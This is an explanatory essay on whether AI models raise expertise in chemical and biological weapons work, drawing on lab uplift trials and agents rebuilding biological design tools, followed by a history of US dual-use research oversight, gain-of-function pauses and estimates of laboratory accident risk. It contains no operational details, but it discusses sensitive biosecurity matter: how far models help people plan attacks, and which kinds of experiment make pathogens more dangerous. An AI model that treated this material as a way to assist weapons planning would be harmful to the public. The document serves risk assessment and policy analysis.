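Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with extra software tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols the biologists wrote with the model's help. On this task, a doctorate seems to have added little to what the model could do, and someone with less training might have done about as well by giving the model the whole task. That would be replacement, but the trial had no less-trained group to test this. Anthropic adds that the procedure would be difficult even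 for experts with a perfect protocol.

Open-ended planning produced weaker results. Ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside graders judged no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they saw no clear advance on earlier models. For Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic used five teams of three, each with a biologist, a person with operational expertise and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquisition and production. All five chose the same broad class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

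Anthropic does not describe a group that worked without AI in either planning exercise, so the results show what people could produce with the models but not how much the models helped them.

Specialists in biological defence did better than the other biologists. With Mythos Preview, they consistently produced scenarios they rated as largely feasible. This suggests that expertise still matters when everyone has the same model. But the specialists rated their own work, whereas outside experts graded the other biologists' plans. Anthropic also assumes that such specialists could find a credible route without AI, so their success doesn't show that they gained more from it.

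### The plant-disease exercise

The strongest evidence for replacement comes from a defensive task in which Anthropic asked six teams to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists.

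Independent experts graded the plans for scientific quality and feasibility. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both. The graders also estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is about two working days, so by these estimates AI saved more than 95% of the time.

Anthropic concluded that access to the model had apparently cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability. With only six teams, however, luck could easily have decided the order. Even if training made no difference, generalists would take the top two places about one time in five. The result is weak evidence of an advantage for generalists, and it doesn't rule out a modest one for specialists.

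The exercise also had no teams without AI, so it is unclear how much the model narrowed the gap between specialists and non-specialists. Specialists may have been far ahead without it, or two days may have been too short for anyone to make much use of specialist knowledge, leaving little gap to narrow. The time saving is also uncertain, because it depends on the graders' guess at how long the work would have taken without AI.

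When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders still could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation that worked on the exercise, concluded that generalists had largely closed the gap but that specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details. For example, they pointed out a trade-off the model had not mentioned between several resistance genes.

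Together, the two exercises are reasonable evidence that current models can help a good biologist perform nearly as well as a specialist on a task like this one. The goal was clear, the disease has a large scientific literature, and every team had someone whose job was to get the most out of the model, so a biologist working alone might do worse.

### Signs that the most skilled gain more

Anthropic, by contrast, concluded from its chemistry exercises for Mythos 5 that the model's performance matched the user's scientific expertise, so people who knew more and were better at drawing answers out of it got more from it. Ten chemists with doctorates did a paper exercise about novel chemical weapons, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic calls these chemists non-experts because they did not specialise in weapons, although a chemist with a doctorate is an expert by most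 standards. The model gave those who used it a moderate amount of help. A separate panel of specialists in chemical defence rated its help higher, at or near the level of a specialist in a few areas.

This conclusion rests on comparing people who did different exercises, and the specialists may have been better at using AI. The rating scale is also a poor measure of how much each person gained. It runs from 0, for help no better than a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. A score of 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Such help gives a generalist knowledge that a specialist mostly has already. Specialists could therefore rate a model higher than generalists do and still benefit less from it.

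There is better evidence about why expertise might matter. In testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. Some errors were large, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten. The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, which a user would need to know the field to notice.

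People who lack expertise in a field may overrate the help AI gives them there. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview said independently that it helped most where the user knew least, which suggests that it may substitute for missing expertise. One warned that this impression might arise partly because people struggle to recognise errors outside their own field.

Anthropic also gave the Mythos 5.1 task to some of its STEM fellows, who have scientific training but were not on its expert panel. The fellows' plans received marginal ratings for feasibility, whereas the experts rated their own as largely feasible. The fellows found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. But they also said that the model criticised weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, so it provided at least some of the judgement they needed.

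### Knowledge and judgement

AI can both add to a user's expertise and replace some of it if expertise has several parts. A specialist knows many facts, and also has a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing and which numbers look wrong. Current models can supply much of the knowledge but are less reliable at the judgement, so a user who already has that judgement can do more with them.

SecureBio saw a similar pattern in an OpenAI model released to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model outscored every human expert on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests. It answered 68% of the questions correctly on one test, which covers facts that only a handful of specialists in the world know. SecureBio's virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformatics specialists also tried the model without its safeguards. They found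 that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because of its limited judgement and perspective.

SecureBio's finding is the opinion of a few scientists who used the model, and there was no comparison group. It is useful mainly because the scientists were experts and did not work for the model's developer. It also suggests that a model can substantially help trained people before it can replace them.

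The models' judgement has improved more slowly than their knowledge. In April, Anthropic's testers said that Mythos Preview proposed overcomplicated plans and failed to point out bad assumptions. Mythos 5 sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but carried out the plan anyway. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

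The same weakness appeared in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from two exercises with Mythos 5.2, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. A team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were.

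Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the Mythos 5.2 reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the Opus 5.5 reports. In the phage exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without AI, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other exercise. These figures suggest that experts save a lot of time, but they are all estimates of what would have happened without AI. The value of the time saved also depends on the quality of the work, since a plan that scores 3 out of 10 may still need months of work from someone with the judgement to fix it.

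Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that exercises like these would predict a sudden jump in capability. That doubt seems justified if judgement is the main thing missing. Once a model has nearly all the necessary knowledge, better judgement could greatly increase what a generalist can do with it, even if scores on knowledge tests barely change.

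### Why experts are hard to study

Experts are scarce, and they differ more from one another than beginners do. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, but they will approach a task differently and may use AI differently too. This variation makes the effect of AI hard to detect in a small trial.

A trial that randomly splits people into two equal groups needs about 126 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary). The Mythos Preview protocol trial had 12 people in one group and six in the other, so an effect would have to be about three times as large to have the same chance of being detected. Recruiting 126 specialists for two days would be expensive, and some fields may not have that many.

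Plans for something new are also hard to grade, because graders can't mark them against a checklist as they can a known procedure. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, the lowest possible score. With so few raters, one more opinion either way could change how the result looks.

In September 2026, outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but noted that Anthropic's judgement might depend on fewer than ten experts. They urged the company to recruit more experts and to develop automated tests of the obstacles that matter most.

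The reviewers also suspected that one of the existing automated tests understated what the model could do. In that test, models and 57 skilled human candidates analysed a set of RNA sequences and designed new ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of the humans at predicting how sequences would perform, and that one of its eight attempts beat the best human. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times as many resources as the model. When Anthropic gave models a larger budget and access to earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, which gives the reviewers' suspicion some support.

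The reviewers' most serious concern was that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Frontier Design had taken part in the plant-disease exercise, a much narrower task than checking the company's overall conclusion against its unpublished evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before its release later in September. Outside testing is better than none, but the reviewers wanted an assessor who could see all the evidence and ask follow-up questions.

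### Comparing each expert with themselves

One proposal for dealing with the differences between experts is a crossover trial. Each person does one task with only the internet and another of similar difficulty with AI as well. Half the participants use AI for the first task and half for the second, so that practice or tiredness doesn't favour either condition. The researchers then compare each person's results with and without AI, so large differences in skill between participants matter less.

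Under the usual assumptions, a crossover trial needs only (1 − r)/2 times as many participants as a trial with two separate groups, where r is the correlation between the same person's scores on the two tasks. If r is 0.7, the earlier example would need about 19 participants instead of 126. One reader of the proposal pointed out that with a hundred or so experts, ordinary random assignment would probably work well enough.

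In a crossover trial, the two research tasks are rarely equally difficult, and people who use AI first may learn something from it that they then apply without it, which would make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is. Judges would still have to grade the work, preferably without knowing which work was done with AI.

The design would also need to compare how much specialists and generalists gain from AI, to show whether it adds to expertise or replaces it. That requires results for both groups with and without AI. OpenAI's 2024 trial covered all four combinations for experts and students, but Anthropic's main exercises in 2026 each left some out.

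| Exercise | Specialists with AI | Specialists without AI | Other scientists with AI | Other scientists without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology protocol, Mythos Preview | None | None | 12 people | 6 people |
| Chemistry, Mythos 5 | A separate panel | None | 7 people | 3 people |
| Plant disease, Mythos 5 | 3 teams | None | 3 teams | None |
| Plant disease, Mythos 5.1 | 2 teams | None | 3 teams | None |

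None of these exercises measured how specialists perform without AI, so specialists' gains from using it can't be calculated. This is the most important gap in the evidence, and filling it wouldn't require a dangerous task. A crop-protection exercise with 20 specialists and 20 generalists, each working once with AI and once without, would provide more evidence about addition and replacement than any of the exercises in the table.

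### Coding agents and design software

The exercises so far mostly tested people who used a model as an adviser or research assistant. Coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps, can also do some of the computer work, including running biological design tools. Righetti and colleagues note that in 2023 GPT-4 could give users step-by-step instructions for protein-design software, whereas agents can now carry out some of these workflows. In one project, agents combined several tools to design working nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins.

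Agents can also rebuild such tools. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol scientific papers describing biological AI tools and asked it to reproduce them. Its versions averaged 82% of the performance reported in the papers. In a small demonstration by Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to adapt a biological model over a weekend. They had no comparison group and acknowledge that measuring how much the agent helped would require a formal study.

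An agent replaces expertise for people who could not previously use the software. It helps experts who could already use it mainly by letting them try many more designs. If each design had an independent 1% chance of working, ten designs would give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred would give about 63%.

A design that looks good on a computer may fail in reality, so someone has to test it. People with a laboratory and the skill to use it can therefore benefit most from a large supply of designs. A beginner with the same AI agent could produce just as many designs but couldn't find out which ones worked. So even if an agent makes the software equally easy for everyone, it may widen the gap between what experts and novices can achieve. That could change if automated laboratories become widely available.

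The benefit to experts also depends on how well the design tools predict what will work, and those predictions may be limited more by data than by programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 with modern hardware. The protein data it learned from took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion. Where the necessary data don't exist, an agent that programs faster won't help an expert much. Righetti and colleagues think the lack of data may be a strong constraint, but expect it to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict.

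## Review of experiments by research institutions

Most people who can test a biological design in a laboratory work for a university, a company or a government, and these employers can review an experiment before it begins. In the United States, the idea that this review should consider how someone might misuse the results comes largely from the Fink committee, which met between April 2002 and January 2003.

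The National Academies asked the committee to examine American rules on research with pathogens, judge whether they could prevent destructive uses of biotechnology, and suggest changes that would still allow legitimate work. The committee found that existing rules might protect laboratory workers and the environment from accidents. But no review body, national or international, had the authority or the responsibility to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse before it started.

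### The experiments behind the Fink report

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had altered the mousepox virus to try to make wild mice infertile. The altered virus killed many of the mice, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone could use the same approach to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The researchers had consulted colleagues before submitting the paper, and the journal's reviewers raised no concerns about misuse. After the criticism, the editor-in-chief reconsidered the decision to publish and stood by it.

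A year later, another team announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. A member of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the journal for publishing the work, but it did not pass. The Fink committee was less worried, because virologists had long expected the result and the method gave terrorists no technical advantage. It saw more risk in the mousepox paper and in a third paper that compared part of the smallpox virus with its counterpart in the vaccine, but did not conclude that journals should have rejected either.

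The mousepox experiment is an awkward case for advance review because its worrying result surprised the researchers. The committee saw no obvious reason why they should not have started the experiment. It also thought that earlier publications gave grounds to predict part of the result, so a reviewer who knew that literature might have asked a useful question.

The committee proposed that informed scientists discuss seven kinds of experiment before anyone did them, or at least before anyone published them in full. The experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make a microbe more harmful, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The categories applied to microbes in general, not to a fixed list of dangerous ones.

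Advance review was one of the committee's seven recommendations. The committee also wanted scientific societies to teach biologists about misuse, journals to screen papers voluntarily, and the government to set up an advisory board. It relied on existing law for the security of materials and the people who handle them. The last two recommendations were for regular contact between biologists and security agencies, and for an international forum to harmonize rules across countries.

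### Why the committee relied on scientists

The committee took as its model the response to gene splicing in the 1970s. Scientists who met at Asilomar, in California, in 1975 drew up their own safety rules for the new technique, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned them into guidelines. Institutions set up biosafety committees to apply the guidelines. The National Academies credited the guidelines with preventing harm while research moved quickly, partly because NIH could relax them as evidence about the risks improved.

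The Fink committee doubted that a regulation could define in advance which research was acceptable. Each of its three cases had required someone to judge how new the result was and what it could be used for, and the committee thought only scientists in the relevant field could do that. It also worried that vague restrictions would drive people away from research on defences. And since other countries did similar work, strict American rules might hold back American science without making anyone much safer.

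It relied partly on conscience but also proposed a system of review. An institution's biosafety committee would first review worrying plans and could refer difficult ones to an expanded national committee at NIH, and possibly to the NIH director, for approval or denial. The system would apply to universities, companies and government laboratories, regardless of who funded the work.

Some people thought this was still too trusting. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) noted that the Fink committee's members came mostly from universities and that its report largely represented scientists' response. It quoted Elisa Harris, who told a 2006 meeting that neither self-governance nor regulation would be enough on its own. At another meeting that year, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that biosafety committees "can't do biosecurity" because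 nobody had taught their members how to think about misuse.

The Fink system would regulate only experts and people working under them, since it covered scientists with experimental plans to submit and results to publish. The committee considered it impractical to track everyone with some training in microbiology. For people who lacked the skill to isolate or grow pathogens, it recommended limiting access to existing collections. The report thus already treated the two groups differently, relying mainly on restricted access to materials to stop novices and adding review by colleagues for experts.

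Review of this kind also assumes that the expert is honest. It can make it less likely that a well-meaning scientist creates something that others misuse, but it is a much weaker obstacle to a scientist who means harm. The committee acknowledged that identifying worrying research would not stop a determined individual. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, a panel reading his plans for vaccine research would have found legitimate work, because the plans did not mention the attack he intended.

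### From the proposal to the policies of 2012 and 2014

The government started with the advisory board, chartering the NSABB in March 2004. The board first met in the summer of 2005. According to Shea, it could have up to 25 voting members from fields such as biology, law and security, none of them federal employees, while officials from the agencies that fund research took part without a vote. The NSABB could advise but had no power to approve or forbid an experiment.

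In 2007 the board proposed a review system that would begin with scientists assessing their own projects. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts that the proposal received no official response for more than four years. A dispute in late 2011 over two papers about making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets revived it. NIH had funded both teams. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their manuscripts.

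*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required federal agencies to review the research they conducted or funded. A second policy extended the duty to research institutions from September 2015. Both were narrower than the Fink proposal. They covered only experiments that involved one of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and that might have one of seven effects, which resemble the Fink categories. They also did not apply to institutions without federal funding. A policy issued in 2024 superseded both.

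### Who can stop an experiment

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014), review begins with the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. As soon as a project involves a listed agent, the investigator must notify the institution and say whether any of the seven effects is likely. The investigator can also stop the work at this point by not proposing it, and has reason to do so because a review takes time and a positive finding brings conditions that may last as long as the project.

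Investigators may also fail to recognize that their research could be misused. Thomann (2012), in *Duke University Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)*, described three projects that Duke reviewed in 2006 and 2007 for possible misuse. In two of them, the investigator had addressed laboratory safety but not misuse. In the third, an official at the funding agency raised the concern after the agency had approved the grant. Thomann concluded that investigators were not fully ready to identify such research themselves, although training could help.

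An institutional committee of at least five people then checks the investigator's answers. It decides whether the listed effects apply and, if they do, whether the project is dual-use research of concern. If it is, work should not proceed until there is an approved plan for managing the risk.

Committee members have to step aside if they are involved in the project or have a direct financial interest in it. But they may still work for an institution that wants the grant, and they may need the investigator's goodwill when their own projects come up for review. The policy also requires institutions to let an investigator appeal a finding that a project is of concern, but gives no such right to a colleague who thinks the committee was wrong to clear one.

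If the committee decides that none of the seven effects applies, the review ends and the institution does not have to tell the government. A funding agency separately assesses the projects it pays for, so it may catch a mistake by the committee. Privately funded projects at the same institution do not get this second check, because the government hears about them only if the committee finds that at least one effect applies.

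For a project of concern, the institution has 90 days to send the government a draft plan to reduce the risk. The plan might change the design of the experiment, add security measures or specify how the researchers will communicate the results. The funding agency should approve a final version within 60 days. If no plan would reduce the risk enough, the agency can classify the work, refuse or withdraw funding, or ask the researchers to leave details out of their publications.

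The funding agency is the only participant with a strong power to stop federally funded work, but it may have chosen the project because it thought the research valuable. For a privately funded project, NIH refers the plan to a suitable agency, which has no grant to withdraw. That agency can still put pressure on the institution, because an institution that breaks the policy can lose federal funding for its other life-science research. But institutions are expected to report their own violations, and such a heavy penalty gives them a reason not to look for any.

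The policy was not meant to stop much research. It states that calling a project dual-use research of concern does not generally mean scientists should not do the work or publish it.

### How often review changed anything

Published figures are scarce, and they come from several different systems.

| Reviewer | Period | Projects flagged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, a British research funder | 2005 to 2006 | 3 | None judged a concern on balance |
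| Duke University | 2006 to 2007 | 3 described | One redesigned, one given extra precautions, one unchanged |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | 2 | Neither funded, because of scientific merit |
| NIH | After the 2012 policy | 10 of 785 with listed agents | Precautions agreed with the researchers |

None of these reviewers reported stopping a project because of the risk of misuse. The NIH figures are the most informative because they include the number of projects examined. Among projects that used a listed agent, NIH designated ten of the 381 at outside institutions and none of the 404 in its own laboratories. Seven of the ten involved influenza.

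Rappert found the low numbers remarkable, because the United States had spent billions of dollars on biodefence after 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to raise concerns. A rate of about 1% could mean that little research is dangerous, but part of his explanation is that reviewers look at experiments one at a time and weigh uncertain harms against expected benefits, with no agreed way of measuring either. A single project rarely adds enough to existing knowledge to look alarming. Duke had already decided that the official definition described an "unlikely status", and told its committee to also consider risks that build up over a series of projects.

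Reviewers may also lack the time or training to notice problems. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) surveyed biosafety and biosecurity staff in the United States for *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*. About 70% said they spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety, which mainly means preventing accidents, while only about 7% said they spent that much on biosecurity. Fifty of the 407 people who answered did not know whether their workplace did research covered by the 2014 policy. Not all of them would have needed to know, but that is a surprisingly large number for people in this line of work.

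*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* reports that critics say the 2014 policy and its successor miss worrying research, discourage valuable work, and take too much time. These complaints are compatible because a list of agents can cover harmless projects and leave out dangerous ones.

Reviewers would also find little if scientists dropped their riskiest ideas before proposing them. The best-known evidence is a survey of life scientists that the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) published in 2009, before either federal policy existed. About 15% of respondents said they had changed what they did because of concern about misuse, for example by avoiding a project, ending a collaboration or limiting what they communicated.

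This suggests that some experts restrain themselves without being told to. It is unclear how many do, because fewer than one in five invited scientists completed the survey, and those who worried about misuse were probably more likely to reply. If none of the scientists who didn't respond had changed anything, the 15% would amount to less than 3% of those invited. The answers also cannot show whether the abandoned work was dangerous or whether somebody else did it instead.

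### Horsepox and private money

The public learned in 2017 that virologists at the University of Alberta, in Canada, had synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had funded the work, hoping to develop a vaccine. Critics objected that the project showed a skilled team could recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated decades earlier. Defenders of the project replied that virologists already knew this was possible, an argument similar to the Fink committee's about poliovirus. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* now recommends using the case to train review committees.

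The American policy of 2014 did not cover the project, which was privately funded. Outside the United States, the policy applies only to institutions that receive US government money for research with a listed agent. Canadian law still applied to the laboratory.

The policy would also have missed the experiment because horsepox was not on its list of 15 agents. An American university could have done the same work with a federal grant without having to review it under the policy, though it could have chosen to. The Fink committee had proposed rules based on what an experiment might lead to, which would have been more likely to catch it. Those rules would also have covered private work in the United States, but not in Canada unless Canada had adopted something similar. The committee had warned that an American system would "afford little protection" if other countries did not follow.

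The funding gap also exists within the United States. Once an institution takes federal money for life-science research, the 2014 policy covers all its work with the listed agents, including work that a company pays for. An institution that takes none is exempt even if it works with Ebola virus, though it must still obey the select agent law. In Gillum and colleagues' survey, 67 of the 450 people who answered said their workplace received no US government funding. The survey probably underrepresents such workplaces, because it recruited partly through a list of biosafety committees registered with NIH.

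Some companies review their research anyway, but in the small group of respondents from commercial organisations, only 28% said their workplace reviewed experiments that the policy did not cover, compared with 52% of respondents from academic organisations. A team with millions of dollars of its own, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, could work without federal grants, and so without this form of review.

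### The case for early advice

Defenders of institutional review expect it to refuse few projects. Thomann started from the premise that most scientists are "good people doing good things" who have never considered how someone else might use their results. On this view, review's main task is to make them consider this while they can still change the experiment. The Fink committee also thought the planning stage important, because scientists may have discussed their results at conferences and with colleagues by the time they submit a paper.

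Duke's three cases give this argument some support. One investigator replaced a toxin component with a harmless substitute after the committee raised the possibility of misuse. Another took a training course and added a plan for recognising and handling an unexpectedly dangerous result, which might have helped the mousepox researchers. Neither change would appear in a count of refused projects. Thomann also reported that the reviews took only a modest amount of time, and Duke applied them to far more research than the government required.

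Even so, Thomann called the benefit of review "plausible but unproven". The three cases come from one university that had taken an unusually early interest in the subject, and nobody knows what the investigators would have done without the committee. Institutions may already hold better evidence. The 2014 policy generally required them to keep records of their reviews and risk plans for at least eight years, and these records could show how often a committee's advice changed an experiment. But the policy did not require institutions to publish the outcomes, only to explain their review process to anyone who asked.

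## Research pauses and conditions on government funding

Committees that judge experiments one at a time rarely reject any. A pause stops a whole class of research until someone decides whether it should continue. Scientists have agreed to some pauses voluntarily, and the US government has imposed others by withholding funding.

| Pause | Who called it | What it stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
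| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 leading scientists | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, worldwide | About seven months |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | 39 influenza researchers | Work that made the virus spread more easily between mammals, worldwide | A year |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | The White House | Federally funded work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Three years and two months |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Creation of mirror bacteria, worldwide | Still in place |
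| Dangerous gain-of-function, 2025 | President Trump | Federally funded work with any pathogen or toxin that meets a broad definition | Still in place in late November 2026 |

### Pauses that scientists agreed among themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They didn't know whether the results would be harmful. At the Asilomar conference the following February, most participants agreed that the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause, which lasted only seven months.

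The safety rules from Asilomar soon became a condition of funding. NIH based its 1976 guidelines on them, and institutions must follow those guidelines as a term of their grants, according to NIH's summary of proposed changes (2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Like the guidelines, the new policy would apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

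The next voluntary pause followed the dispute over the two H5N1 papers. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The natural virus rarely passed between people but often killed those who caught it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases by February 2013, 364 of them fatal. The real death rate was probably lower, since mild cases often go unrecorded. The altered viruses seemed milder in ferrets than the natural one, but nobody knew how they would behave in people.

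The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and to let governments consider new rules. After a year, they ended the pause in countries that had settled their rules. Scientists in the United States, and those elsewhere with US grants, had to wait until the US government set conditions the following month.

The pause applied in several countries at once, which no single government could have arranged so quickly. That was possible because few laboratories did this work and most of their leaders signed. But those leaders also decided when the pause ended, and their careers and grants depended on resuming the work.

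Mirror life was easier to give up because nobody was close to creating it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought the creation of such bacteria was probably at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody attempt it without strong evidence that the bacteria would be safe. One of the scientists, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

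The agreement is not binding, and some scientists think a formal ban would be premature. No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Science news story. But by then the United States had made mirror organisms ineligible for federal funding, less than two years after the scientists' warning. The agreement will be tested if someone comes close to creating a mirror organism and has a good medical reason to continue.

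### The American pause of 2014

The government's first broad pause followed a series of accidents in its own laboratories. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus, and the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent H5N1 to another. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, and nobody is known to have fallen ill, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could be trusted not to make mistakes.

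On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. The Scientist, a magazine for biologists, reported that the laboratory lapses prompted the decision. The White House asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop such research voluntarily. They could go on testing natural viruses unless they expected the tests to have one of these effects.

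NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been developing laboratory animals for testing drugs and vaccines while the virus was killing people in the Middle East. Virologists could fairly say that the pause had stopped urgently needed work. The exemptions limited the damage but also show how poorly the original definition separated dangerous projects from useful ones.

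### Estimates of accident risk

The government wanted a better account of the risks and benefits before it lifted the pause. Scientists had already tried to calculate the chance that an accident would cause a pandemic, and their estimates differed greatly.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated the risk that laboratory work on transmissible new influenza viruses would start a pandemic. American records suggested about a 0.2% chance of an infection per high-containment laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that a worker infected with such a virus would start a wide outbreak, which gave a yearly chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each laboratory. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the expected toll at between 2,000 and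 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch H5N1 team, replied that these figures did not account for the precautions in his laboratory, such as vaccinated staff and extra containment. He calculated that an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, once in 10,000 years, is a rate more than three million times as high.

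Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. But multiplying the failure rates of safeguards is reliable only if they fail independently, and a worker who doesn't notice an exposure, or hides it, can defeat several at once. Past cases also weigh against his figure. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing infections spread to other people. The influenza virus that appeared in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

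The government commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to do a fuller analysis, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, partly because there was too little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories. It found that only a small part of gain-of-function research could create a virus substantially more dangerous than those already in nature.

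The NSABB built on this work in May 2016, when it advised the government to concentrate on experiments likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly harmful and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. It recommended an extra review before such projects were funded and said that some should not go ahead at all. It also wanted the government to look for ways to oversee privately funded work. In effect, the board narrowed the question from whether gain-of-function research was acceptable to which experiments were worth the risk. That was a sensible change, but it still required someone to recognise those experiments in advance.

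### The review that replaced the pause

NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), introduced a special review. The Verge Today (2017) described it as an extra layer of review before the final funding decision. The funding agency, usually NIH, first decided whether a proposal was scientifically worthwhile. If its staff also thought the work could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen that had been made more dangerous, they referred the proposal to an HHS panel. The panel weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which decided whether to fund the project. Surveillance and vaccine development were generally exempt.

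By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects. They included work by Fouchier and by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who had led the other H5N1 team. The panel cleared both in 2018, but the public learned of the decisions from journalists in 2019.

Three reviews in five years could mean that few scientists proposed such work, or that NIH rarely referred it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in January 2023 and found that the department had not defined "reasonably anticipated," so staff at different agencies could interpret the test differently. The department also published little about the panel's members or their expertise. The GAO didn't show that officials had missed any dangerous projects, but its findings mean that the low number of reviews isn't evidence that they caught them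 all.

In an earlier case, officials tried to judge in advance whether an experiment was dangerous, then relied on the scientists to tell them if they had been wrong. In 2016 NIH asked the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance whether its planned work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, fell under the pause. NIH then let the work proceed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than expected. One altered virus later made mice sicker than the original had. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the episode doesn't explain the pandemic.

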